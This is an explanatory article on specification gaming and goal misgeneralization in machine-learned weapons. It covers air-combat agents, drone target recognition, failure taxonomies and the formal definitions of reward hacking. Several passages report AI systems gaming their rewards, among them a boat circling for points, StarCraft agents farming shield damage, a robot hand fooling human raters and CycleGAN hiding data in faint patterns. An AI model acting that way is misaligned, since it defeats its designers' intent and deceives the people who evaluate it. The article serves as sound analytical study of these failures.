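# Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization in weapons built with machine learning

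## Which parts of a weapon are learned, and how training shapes them

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are two ways a machine-learning system can competently pursue something other than what its designers wanted. In specification gaming, the system scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. In goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the designers wrote the right objective, the system learns a different goal that matched the intended one during training, and keeps pursuing it in new situations where the two differ. Both concern learned behaviour, so it matters which parts of a weapon engineers train and which they write by hand.

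Automatic flight is much older than machine learning, and the autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems in service follow explicit rules. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to a general lack of trust in AI. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, for example, takes the controls when the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot is not reacting, and an engineer can point to the rule that made it do so. A learned component is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, and it contains no such rule. A training program sets the weights so that the network does well on some measure. Engineers choose the measure and the training material, but they usually cannot tell from the weights why the network behaves as it does.

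### Learning from labels

In supervised learning, people supply the right answers in advance. The product is often a classifier, a learned rule that assigns a label, such as "tank", to sensor data. A neural network classifier takes in an image and produces a score for each possible label. The training program measures how far those scores are from the correct answer, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over all the training images until the average error is small. Engineers then test the network on labelled images that they held back from training.

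Suppose a company wants a small attack drone to recognise military vehicles. Its staff collect video from earlier flights, draw a box around every vehicle and label each box "truck", "tank" or "light armoured vehicle". After training, the network takes a new frame from the drone's camera and outputs boxes, each with a label and a score. Ordinary steering software can then keep the drone pointed at one of the boxes. The training labels show only which parts of which frames contain a tank, and nobody gives the network a definition of one.

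### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward rather than being shown the correct action. Training adjusts the system's behaviour to increase the reward. The result is a policy, the learned rule that turns observations into actions. Formally, a policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over time. Pope and colleagues added a bonus for varying the choice of action, so that the policy would keep exploring.

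The AlphaDogfight Trials were a contest of simulated F-16 dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The organisers wanted agents that could win a dogfight, but the simulator measured something narrower. It did not model bullets. Instead, an agent did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage rate was (3,000 − d) / 2,500 per second, which fell from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An agent won when its opponent's health reached zero or its opponent dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet.

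An untrained agent almost never gets an opponent into such a narrow cone, so the simulator's own reward is nearly always zero and gives the agent nothing to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore wrote a denser reward. Their agent had three specialised policies and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. This fourth policy earned up to about 5 points a step for holding a firing position and lost about as many for being in the opponent's sights. It lost up to 1 point for pointing the nose away from the opponent and up to 4 for flying too low, with half of that altitude penalty applied at 1,300 feet. The terms are added together, so by this arithmetic an agent with a perfect shot at 1,100 feet still gains about a point, although it is only 100 feet above the altitude at which it loses the match. Fighter pilots advised on the design, and a former pilot and an Air Force officer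 watched playbacks while the team reworked the rewards of the specialised policies. The finished agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five to nil and came second in the contest.

Each term in that sum is a proxy, a measurable quantity or cue that stands in for what the designers want. Nose angle stands in for aiming, altitude for not crashing, and damage inside a cone for shooting down an opponent. The designers may also leave something they care about out of the sum. DARPA's follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution, put learned agents into a real jet, but its early simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The engineers added such rules before live flight. By then the simulated agents, which had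 no training in safety limits or combat training rules, had beaten human pilots five times out of five, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Those wins are weaker evidence than they look, because the agents were not penalised for manoeuvres that would have damaged a real F-16.

### The situations of training and the situations of use

Whichever method engineers use, the result depends on the training distribution, which is the set of situations the system learned from and how often each occurred. In a simulator, somebody has to choose this mixture. Pope and colleagues trained their agent against thirty opponents and copies of itself, raised the share of matches against opponents that were hard for it, and kept each opponent's share between 0.2% and 11.7%. They trained two of the three specialised policies mostly from starts in which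 one aircraft already had the other in its sights, so those policies practised shooting and evading much more than the long manoeuvring that comes before.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system is trained in and those it is used in. For a vehicle classifier, it might be snow on the ground or a new camera. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), by a US Air Force test pilot, describes a large shift in air combat. The Air Combat Evolution agents that flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, did not have to find their opponent with sensors. The opponent's aircraft sent its own position and motion, which may take fewer than 100 numbers to describe, whereas real sensors could deliver megabits every second. Radar warning receivers also raise false alarms, and infrared cameras lose a target that has too little contrast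 with the sky. An aircraft without GPS falls back on inertial navigation, which can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or worse.

The gap has narrowed since then. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights in which an agent steered the X-62A towards a live T-38 jet using data from an onboard infrared sensor. The source is a company press release about a successful test. An opponent that jams or deceives the sensor would be a further distribution shift.

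Even a shift too small to anticipate can change a policy's results. When Pope and colleagues ran the same policy on a different model of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about one part in a million. The policy acts 50 times per simulated second, so the differences compounded and turned some wins into losses. They retrained every policy on rounded numbers to remove the effect.

### Learned parts in weapons as of late 2026

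Image recognition for the last stretch of a drone's flight is the clearest example of a learned component in combat use. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law and flown by dozens of Ukrainian units. A pilot steers it towards the target area and selects a target on a video screen. A red flash confirms the lock, the pilot lets go of the stick, and the onboard computer flies the last 500 metres. The computer runs a neural network built from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The network was almost certainly trained on labelled footage, although NPR does not describe the procedure. It is presumably fixed before launch, since the drone explodes on arrival and could not use anything it learned in flight on a later mission.

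On the company's account, a human decides to attack, and the learned part determines what the drone hits. If the tracker slipped from the chosen car to the one behind it, the drone would hit a car nobody had chosen. This matters more under jamming, because the lock is partly meant to let the drone finish an attack after the pilot has lost the link. Some target locks involve no learning. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian agency's summary of reporting by Business Insider, notes that this kind of guidance can be a pre-programmed routine or a more advanced system that uses AI. The label "AI drone" is used loosely, so a failure in one of these weapons may have nothing to do with training.

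In other drones the recogniser apparently selects the target too. In July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that people had sent the drone to the general area and that its software then picked the exact target, most likely some propane tanks. If they are right, people decided to launch the drone, and the software chose the target by matching the camera image to a trained category. Systems of this type typically learn from thousands of images. The investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage of this and other strikes, and no communication antennas. The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was steering at the end, but much weaker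 evidence of which object the software had picked out. The claim also comes from one side in a war.

According to Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a drone in Sweden chose its own target and struck it in 2026, but it depended on a map that a person had drawn.

Reward-trained flight control is at an earlier stage and is being tested in aircraft with pilots aboard. Learned agents flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, at up to 1,200 miles per hour and within 2,000 feet of the other jet. They had learned from reward over what programme officials called "billions" of simulations. Engineers changed an agent's behaviour by loading new software from a laptop beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off. This suggests that the agents did not keep learning in flight, and neither Defense News nor Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions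 one that did. The fights were practice, so no agent had to decide whether to fire a live weapon. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights.

The technique has since moved beyond that aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, in which the pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. Engineers are also putting fixed limits around the learned part. In April 2026 the Air Force's Test Pilot School tested safety rules on the X-62A that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits its users have set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). Such rules restrict a policy's actions but don't change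 the goals it learned in training.

Europe's counterpart is Centaur, an air-combat agent from the German defence company Helsing. Helsing (2025) reported that Centaur flew a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic on 28 May and 3 June 2025, in mock combat beyond visual range. Centaur learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent improves by fighting copies of itself, and Helsing claims that it gathers decades of virtual experience in 24 hours. It was trained before the flights, though Helsing does not state outright that its weights stay fixed in flight. Centaur manoeuvred the jet and gave the pilot a fire command when it calculated that a missile should be launched; Breaking Defense describes this as cueing the pilot to fire. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. The pilot therefore decides whether to fire, but the learned policy determines the jet's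 position when the pilot makes that decision and recommends when to fire.

Helsing plans to put Centaur into an uncrewed jet, with a first flight in 2027, and has changed how it trains the agent. Robert Fink, the company's technology chief, explained in dpa-AFX's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten* that users now specify the terrain, time of day and visibility, and a generative system produces the surroundings, so training no longer depends on real recordings. This makes it easy to widen the training distribution, but only to conditions that users think to specify and the generator can render.

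Language-model agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks by writing text and computer commands, learn from both labels and reward. The language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, with the actual next word serving as the label. Developers then usually train it further on reward, from human ratings or from automatic checks such as whether a piece of code runs. Its weights normally stay fixed between releases, but its behaviour varies a great deal with the instructions, documents and tools it receives. In military planning, the agent's output is a draft that an officer can reject before anyone fires. In cyber operations, the agent's commands can themselves be the attack, so a human decides only if somebody has built in an approval step. Fink made this distinction in September 2026, when he said that Helsing does not give its training AI all the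 capabilities of a computer, unlike the much-discussed models of American start-ups.

The two kinds of training can produce a wrong objective in different ways. A policy such as Centaur or the X-62A's agents is trained to raise a reward, and training reinforces any behaviour that does so, whether or not the designers wanted it. The policy can therefore learn to game its reward. A classifier like those aboard the Ukrainian and Russian drones is not rewarded for its actions, but it can learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the system was meant to recognise. If nearly every truck in a company's combat footage was driving along a dirt road, the network can lower its training error by recognising the road instead of the truck, and it may come to rely on the road.

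## Malfunction, design error and misaligned objective: how to tell them apart

If a crew sends a drone guided by a neural network after a military truck and it hits a school bus on a dirt road instead, the wreckage may not show why. A cracked lens might have blurred the picture, or an engineer might have written a rule to attack any moving vehicle longer than six metres. Fog might have made the network's output meaningless. Or the network might have accurately detected the dirt road, which it had learned in training to look for instead of the truck.

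Each problem needs a different fix. A new lens removes the blur, an engineer can rewrite the length rule in an afternoon, and training on more footage shot in fog should help with fog. More footage from the same roads would not fix the last problem and might make it worse.

A malfunction occurs when a component or program departs from its design, as with the cracked lens. In a design error, the system works as built, but the people who wrote its rules or requirements made a mistake, as with the length rule. A system has a misaligned objective when it competently pursues something other than what its designers wanted, as the road-finding network does. The network in the fog has a capability failure because it does its task badly in a new situation, rather than competently pursuing the wrong objective.

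Three questions, asked in order, separate these cases:

1. Did any part depart from its design? If so, there was a malfunction.
2. If not, did a person write the rule that caused the harm? If so, there was a design error.
3. If training produced the behaviour, was the system competent at something unintended, or merely incompetent? Competence at something unintended means a misaligned objective, and incompetence means a capability failure.

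A neural network can malfunction like any other part. To rule this out, an investigator would check that the weights on board match those produced in training and that the processor computes the outputs those weights imply.

A "rule" here means an instruction that the weapon itself carries out, such as the one about six-metre vehicles. A reward scores behaviour without prescribing it, so a badly written reward does not by itself make a case a design error, even though somebody made a mistake in writing it.

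Competence is the hardest thing to establish, and the error rate is not enough to show it. A network that detects roads instead of trucks and a network that fails in fog might both miss 40% of trucks. An investigator has to vary one thing at a time, for example by showing the network trucks in open fields and then empty roads. If it consistently ignores the trucks and draws boxes around the empty roads, it is competent at finding roads. Boxes with no consistent placement would indicate incompetence.

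The test concerns only the weapon. A weapon that has nothing wrong with it can cause the same harm if its crew picks the wrong target or an enemy jams a communications link.

### Harm without a broken part

Carmakers already treat harm from a system that hasn't malfunctioned as a separate problem. Their older standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and assumes that the function would be safe if the electronics worked. ISO (2022) dropped that assumption in a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers "safety of the intended functionality", the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These are either gaps in the specification or limits in what the technology can do.

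One of the standard's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard on a highway. This can happen even when the camera, processor and brakes are all working properly. ISO distinguishes the weakness (here, inaccurate perception) from the triggering condition, the circumstance on the road that led to the mistake. A car can therefore have the weakness for years without causing harm until it encounters a sign that triggers the error. ISO notes that such causes matter particularly for functions that use machine learning, and it lists the insufficiencies of AI algorithms separately from electronic faults.

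These categories only partly match the three-question test. A gap in the specification is a design error, and a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range, is close to a capability failure. Misaligned objectives fit the categories less well. If the reward is part of the specification, a gamed reward could count as a gap in it. But when a network learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, the specification may have had no gap and the network may have had more than enough ability.

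ISO also concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as "systematic faults", the older standard's term for faults built into a design, but it separates the two because they need different countermeasures. The distinction between a broken system and a badly conceived one is therefore partly a convention that helps engineers fix problems. The standard covers mass-produced road vehicles, so it shows engineers recognise that a system can cause harm without breaking, but not that weapons makers manage such harm in the same way.

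*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, makes a more general argument, using the example of US Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. In a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software launched a live missile from a better position. Every component worked as designed. A person wrote the substitution rule, which makes sense in combat, so by the three questions this was a design error.

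Control, a trade magazine for industrial engineers, quotes Leveson as saying that "accidents are occurring even though nothing failed". She blames interactions between components, which software makes more complicated, and thinks most software-related accidents come from wrong or incomplete requirements rather than coding errors. In a passage quoted in *System safety* (2018), she describes safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem". Her accident model includes accidents caused by broken parts and adds what she calls component interaction accidents.

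An engineer who treats safety as a reliability problem tries to make each part less likely to break, often by adding a spare. An engineer who treats it as a control problem first writes down what must never happen, such as a live missile launching during a ferry flight, and then asks what prevents it in the software, the crew's procedures and the management above them. A spare would not have helped the Navy pilot, because a second copy of the software would have picked the same live missile. For the same reason, a second drone with the same weights cannot serve as a check on the first.

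Leveson's approach would also cover the road-finding drone, because nothing in the system enforced the constraint "do not hit buses". It applies whether an engineer wrote the harmful rule or training produced it. That makes it useful for prevention, but diagnosing the failure still requires asking the third question.

### The Pentagon's definition of "failure"

Leveson uses "failure" narrowly, for a component that does not do what its own specification requires. The US military defines it more broadly in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The current text still appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive. That period ended on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published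 a new version by early October.

Under the 2023 text, a failure is an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". A weapon with a jammed rudder does not perform as designed. A weapon with a design error performs as designed but not as intended, as does a drone that competently attacks whatever is on a dirt road. On the natural reading of "or", not performing as intended is enough to count as a failure, so a misaligned objective is one.

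Such a drone seems to have an "inability" in the directive's sense, although a lawyer might object that it may be able to hit trucks and simply steers for something else. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which it defines as force against people or objects, such as the bus, that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

The directive is less helpful about causes. It lists human error, malfunctions, software coding errors, jamming, decoys and several others, but not training. The list is explicitly open-ended, and "human error" could cover a badly written reward. "Unanticipated situations on the battlefield" could cover a learned goal that differs from the intended one in new conditions, although the situation would only be the trigger. The wording is nearly identical to what the Federation of American Scientists quoted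 from the 2012 directive, and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the repetition when the new version came out. So the Pentagon drew up its list before neural networks became the usual way to recognise images.

Other parts of the directive's 2023 text do deal with AI. Testing has to include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and it has to show that any AI is robust "according to design requirements". The second check would miss an error in the requirements themselves. Before a new type of autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials normally have to verify that its makers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This clause evidently allows for unintended behaviour that testing misses. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities.

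An official could therefore record a jammed rudder and a learned bias toward roads under the same word. That is adequate for deciding whether something went wrong, but not for working out what to repair. The update may not change this. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, calls for tighter definitions, but the problem it describes is that people confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

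### Three weapons that learned nothing

The test should also work on weapons that involve no machine learning. Some of these still learn, as the Soviet army's anti-tank dogs did, but people wrote all the rules in the three weapons below.

On the night of 24–25 October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship in the Taiwan Strait. The torpedo, an electric Mark 18, broke the surface, curved left and circled back. The submarine's captain, Richard O'Kane, ordered emergency speed, but the torpedo struck the stern within about half a minute. Seventy-eight men died, and nine survived, including O'Kane.

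Some part of the Mark 18 torpedo almost certainly failed to work as designed. A gyroscope was supposed to hold the torpedo on a set course by moving its rudder, so either the gyroscope went wrong or the rudder jammed. The explosion destroyed the evidence, so nobody can say which. This was a clear malfunction, but a designer could still have done more to prevent the harm. The Mark 18 apparently lacked the device that later torpedoes had to disarm them if they turned back towards the submarine.

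German engineers built the T5 Zaunkönig torpedo, which entered service in September 1943, to sink convoy escorts. Underwater microphones in its nose picked up propeller noise, and the steering turned the torpedo towards the louder side. The loudest propeller nearby could easily be the one on the submarine that had just fired, so the engineers made the torpedo run straight for 400 metres before its homing gear switched on, and the navy ordered crews to dive and go silent after firing. Historians have blamed the T5 for the loss of two U-boats, U-972 and U-377, in the winter of 1943–44. Neither boat left survivors, so the claim is partly guesswork.

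A T5 that homed in on the submarine that fired it would have had no broken part. People had built in the rule "steer for the loudest noise", so under the test this is a design error. "Error" is a little harsh, because the designers had foreseen where loudness would fail as a proxy for an enemy ship and had taken precautions. The navy chose to accept the remaining risk. The Allies soon exploited the same rule by towing noisemakers behind their ships, and the torpedoes steered for the noisemakers instead.

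A T5 torpedo chasing the submarine that fired it looks from the outside like a weapon with a misaligned objective, because it competently pursues something its designers did not want it to pursue. The failure counts as a design error only because an engineer could point to the rule responsible. People disagree about whether failures that are learned, rather than caused by such a rule, are a new kind of failure.

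The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are harder to classify. Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and, at the time, classified them using hand-written criteria. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq, killing the pilot.

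The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes. Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmitters. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's electronic identification signal. The board thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the aircraft's identification equipment, which might not have triggered a warning to the crew.

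The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider picture of which aircraft were in the air. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to trust the system. The board thought that if they had held fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A part probably did depart from its design, although it was in the aircraft and not in the weapon. A person also wrote the rule that caused the harm, which was the missile criteria. An investigator who stopped at the malfunction would order a better power supply for Tornados and leave Patriot just as likely to fire on the next aircraft that did not answer. It is better to ask whether the harm would have happened without each cause, and then apply the three questions to each cause separately. Either a working identification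 set or tighter criteria would probably have saved the Tornado.

The Hornet case is harder to classify. US Central Command's investigation found that Patriot had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile, but the reason is not clear from the public record. Several batteries were operating close together, and some analysts suspect that their overlapping radars produced a false track. If every radar met its specification, this was what Leveson calls a component interaction accident, which counts as a design error under the three questions, but if one radar was faulty, it was a malfunction.

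The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It found that the identification equipment had worked poorly and that Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was a bad match for this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Distribution shift causes a similar problem in learned systems, so a mismatch between expected and actual conditions does not prove that learning was at fault.

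### Where the test gives no clean answer

Learned systems complicate the problem of multiple causes, partly because a mistake in training may only show up in the weapon. Suppose a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus in the AlphaDogfight reward's penalty for flying too low. Training would then produce an agent that flies low with great skill. The agent in the aircraft would have a misaligned objective, since its weights are intact and no written rule tells the jet to descend. But the training program would have departed from its own design, so it is also correct to say that there was a malfunction in how engineers made the weapon.

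Specification gaming always has something of this double character, because a person wrote the objective that the system exploits. Goal misgeneralization need not.

Most real weapons also mix learned parts with written ones. Suppose a trained network gives the school bus a score of 0.62 for "truck", and an engineer has written a rule to attack anything above 0.6. A threshold of 0.9 would have spared the bus, but it might also have made the drone fly past half the real trucks. Whether 0.6 was a design error depends on how many missed trucks the designers should have accepted to avoid hitting a bus, which is not purely an engineering question.

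Sometimes there is too little evidence to judge competence, as with the Russian drone that apparently picked out propane tanks near a Zaporizhzhia petrol station. If its network had learned to look for large metal cylinders when its makers wanted military vehicles, it had a misaligned objective. If it misclassified the tanks in that particular scene, it had a capability failure. If the makers had labelled fuel tanks as targets, the weapon did what they wanted. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need a readable copy of the weights and a way to run the network on other scenes.

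The Zaporizhzhia case also raises the question of whose intention counts. A misaligned objective departs from what the designers wanted, while the Pentagon's "unintended engagement" depends on what commanders and operators wanted. Suppose a company builds a drone to attack every vehicle in a marked area, and a commander who wants to destroy only trucks launches it at a road that farmers use. If it hits a tractor, it has done what its designers wanted, but the engagement is still unintended. Either the company misunderstood what its customer needed, which is a design error, or the commander chose the wrong weapon. An investigator would have to check the contract and the operating manual to find out which, because nothing in the drone would show it.

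## Specification gaming: scoring well while defeating the purpose

Specification gaming is usually defined as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without bringing about the intended outcome. This definition comes from *Specification gaming* (2020), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. Whether a behaviour qualifies therefore depends on whose intention counts. Many researchers call it reward hacking, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results with Krakovna as a co-author, uses the two terms interchangeably.

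Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The score included points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored on average 20% more than human players. Poor steering doesn't explain this failure, because it would have led to a low score.

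The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually summarized as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Among people trying to win boat races, score and racing skill go together because of how people play. A training program that searches for anything that raises the score won't necessarily preserve that link.

### An air-defence example

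Suppose engineers train a policy to control a missile battery that defends a power station. The reward is 1 for each intercept, but the engineers want the power station undamaged and would value each hit on it at −10. Eleven aircraft attack in the simulator.

Policy A fires early, at long range. It shoots down six aircraft, and the other five turn back. Policy B lets the raid come close, where its missiles rarely miss and it is too late for any aircraft to turn back. It shoots down nine, and the remaining two each hit the power station once.

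| Policy | Intercepts | Hits on the site | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 9 | −20 |

Training on this reward favours B. Designers can easily make this mistake because they can count intercepts but not the aircraft that turned back.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal condition for this pattern. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect from the proxy, and J₂(π) the total it can expect from the true reward. The two rewards are "hackable" if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, π and π′, such that

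J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy's value and lowers the true value. Switching from A to B raises the proxy's value from 6 to 9 and lowers the true value from 0 to −20.

The condition describes a pair of rewards, whereas Krakovna's definition describes behaviour. A weapon's reward can therefore meet the condition, and so be open to gaming, even if training never produces a policy that games it.

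Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each hit can put A ahead of B and still lead to a bad policy. With a penalty of 1, B still wins by 7 to 6, but any penalty above 1.5 puts A ahead. Suppose a third policy, C, waits slightly less long than B and gets eight intercepts and one hit. With a penalty of 1.8, A scores 6, B scores 5.4 and C scores 6.2. Engineers who had compared only A and B would think they had solved the problem, but training would then produce C, whose true value is −10.

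Training on the true value of "−10 per hit" would still not capture everything the designers want, because a policy that also shot down a passing airliner would lose no points for it. Weapon designers usually can't write down a true reward, whereas Skalse and colleagues can because they are doing mathematics.

### How rare safe proxies are

Skalse and colleagues looked for proxies that nobody could game, using the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards only the attic can be gamed, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

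Even the safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine days in ten, scores only 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an agent may use any randomised policy, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so scores every policy the same. If the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, there is always a safe pair of rewards outside these two cases.

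The result is less alarming than it sounds because the definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training is very unlikely to move from one to the other. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built imperfect proxies by hand in nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Gaming is therefore common in practice but far from certain, even though nearly every proxy can be gamed in principle. It can also start late. In some experiments, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The battery's policy could likewise improve by both measures until it learned the advantage of waiting.

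*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining reward hacking relative to an existing base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy must correlate with the true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. If the battery's human crews normally let nothing through, B counts as reward hacking. If they normally allow three hits, for a true value of −30, B is an improvement and doesn't count, although A would be better still.

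The second definition would be more useful to an army deciding whether to replace its crews. But an army using it would miss that training had taught the battery to let raids come close, which an enemy who noticed could exploit. The stricter definition is therefore better for judging whether a weapon's objective is misaligned.

### Flawed rewards and faulty simulators

The battery's reward was wrong, but a bug in its simulator could have caused the same problem. Suppose the engineers correctly deduct 10 points per hit, but a programming mistake makes the simulator register hits only while the battery's radar is on. A policy that switches off the radar then gets a perfect score, however many times the power station is hit.

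Dharna and colleagues distinguish these cases mainly by how engineers would repair them. A flawed reward needs a new reward, and a faulty simulator needs a bug fix or an extra constraint. Their examples include one of each from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a combat simulation that Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2019. It uses the video game StarCraft II to stage battles between small armies, and a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side.

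Designers training agents to play StarCraft rewarded them for damage to an enemy's health or shields. The Protoss, one of the game's factions, have shields that grow back. Instead of destroying Protoss units, the agents learned to let the shields recover and then shoot the units again, because each cycle earned more reward. Rewarding a missile battery for each intercept is the same mistake, because it also rewards a step towards winning that can be repeated without winning.

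In the other case, the researchers saw rewards rising and thought their agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they found that the units were leaving the area in which the learning agents controlled them. The game's built-in AI, which involved no deep learning, then took over and fought competently. The reward for winning was reasonable, but the simulator let the agents win without learning to fight. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues note that the case would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had fixed it with a penalty instead, so the line between the two categories is fuzzy.

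For a weapon, the distinction matters mostly after training. The learned behaviour carries over to the battlefield in both cases because the weights are already fixed. A battery with policy B would still shoot down many aircraft in a real war, and its operators might be satisfied with it until they counted the hits. A battery that had learned to switch off its radar would be useless from the first raid, but the fault would be much easier to catch in a field trial.

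Sometimes the simulator is itself a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to imitate the shooting game Doom, then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing and even put out fireballs as they formed. These tricks worked only in the imitation, and Ha and Schmidhuber warned that a policy relying on them would fail in the real game. An agent trained in Helsing's generated environments could learn similar tricks if the generator also determines how an opponent or a sensor behaves.

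Having people judge the behaviour directly helps, but they can also be fooled. In a 2017 experiment, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The officers who reviewed playbacks of AlphaDogfight agents could likewise correct only what they could see.

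Specification gaming can also happen without a simulator or reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues (2017) trained a network called CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into street maps and then turn the maps back into the original photographs. A map leaves out most of what is in a photograph, so a perfect reconstruction should be impossible. The network encoded the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. In one case, it restored black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked plain grey. It did well on the stated objective without learning the translation the researchers wanted.

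### Eurisko's fleets

In 1981 and 1982, a computer program called Eurisko designed the winning fleet in a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame set in the science-fiction universe of Traveller. Its author, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, described the victories in *EURISKO* (1983). Eurisko used explicit rules of thumb, not a neural network, to alter its designs, and it wrote new rules from the results.

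Each player had a trillion credits to spend on warships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what the game's designers had calculated to be optimal. The program changed the designs, simulated battles between the versions, worked out how the winner differed from the loser, and turned the difference into a design rule. It ran about 10,000 battles before it found the winning fleet, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, The Computer With A Mind Of Its Own*.

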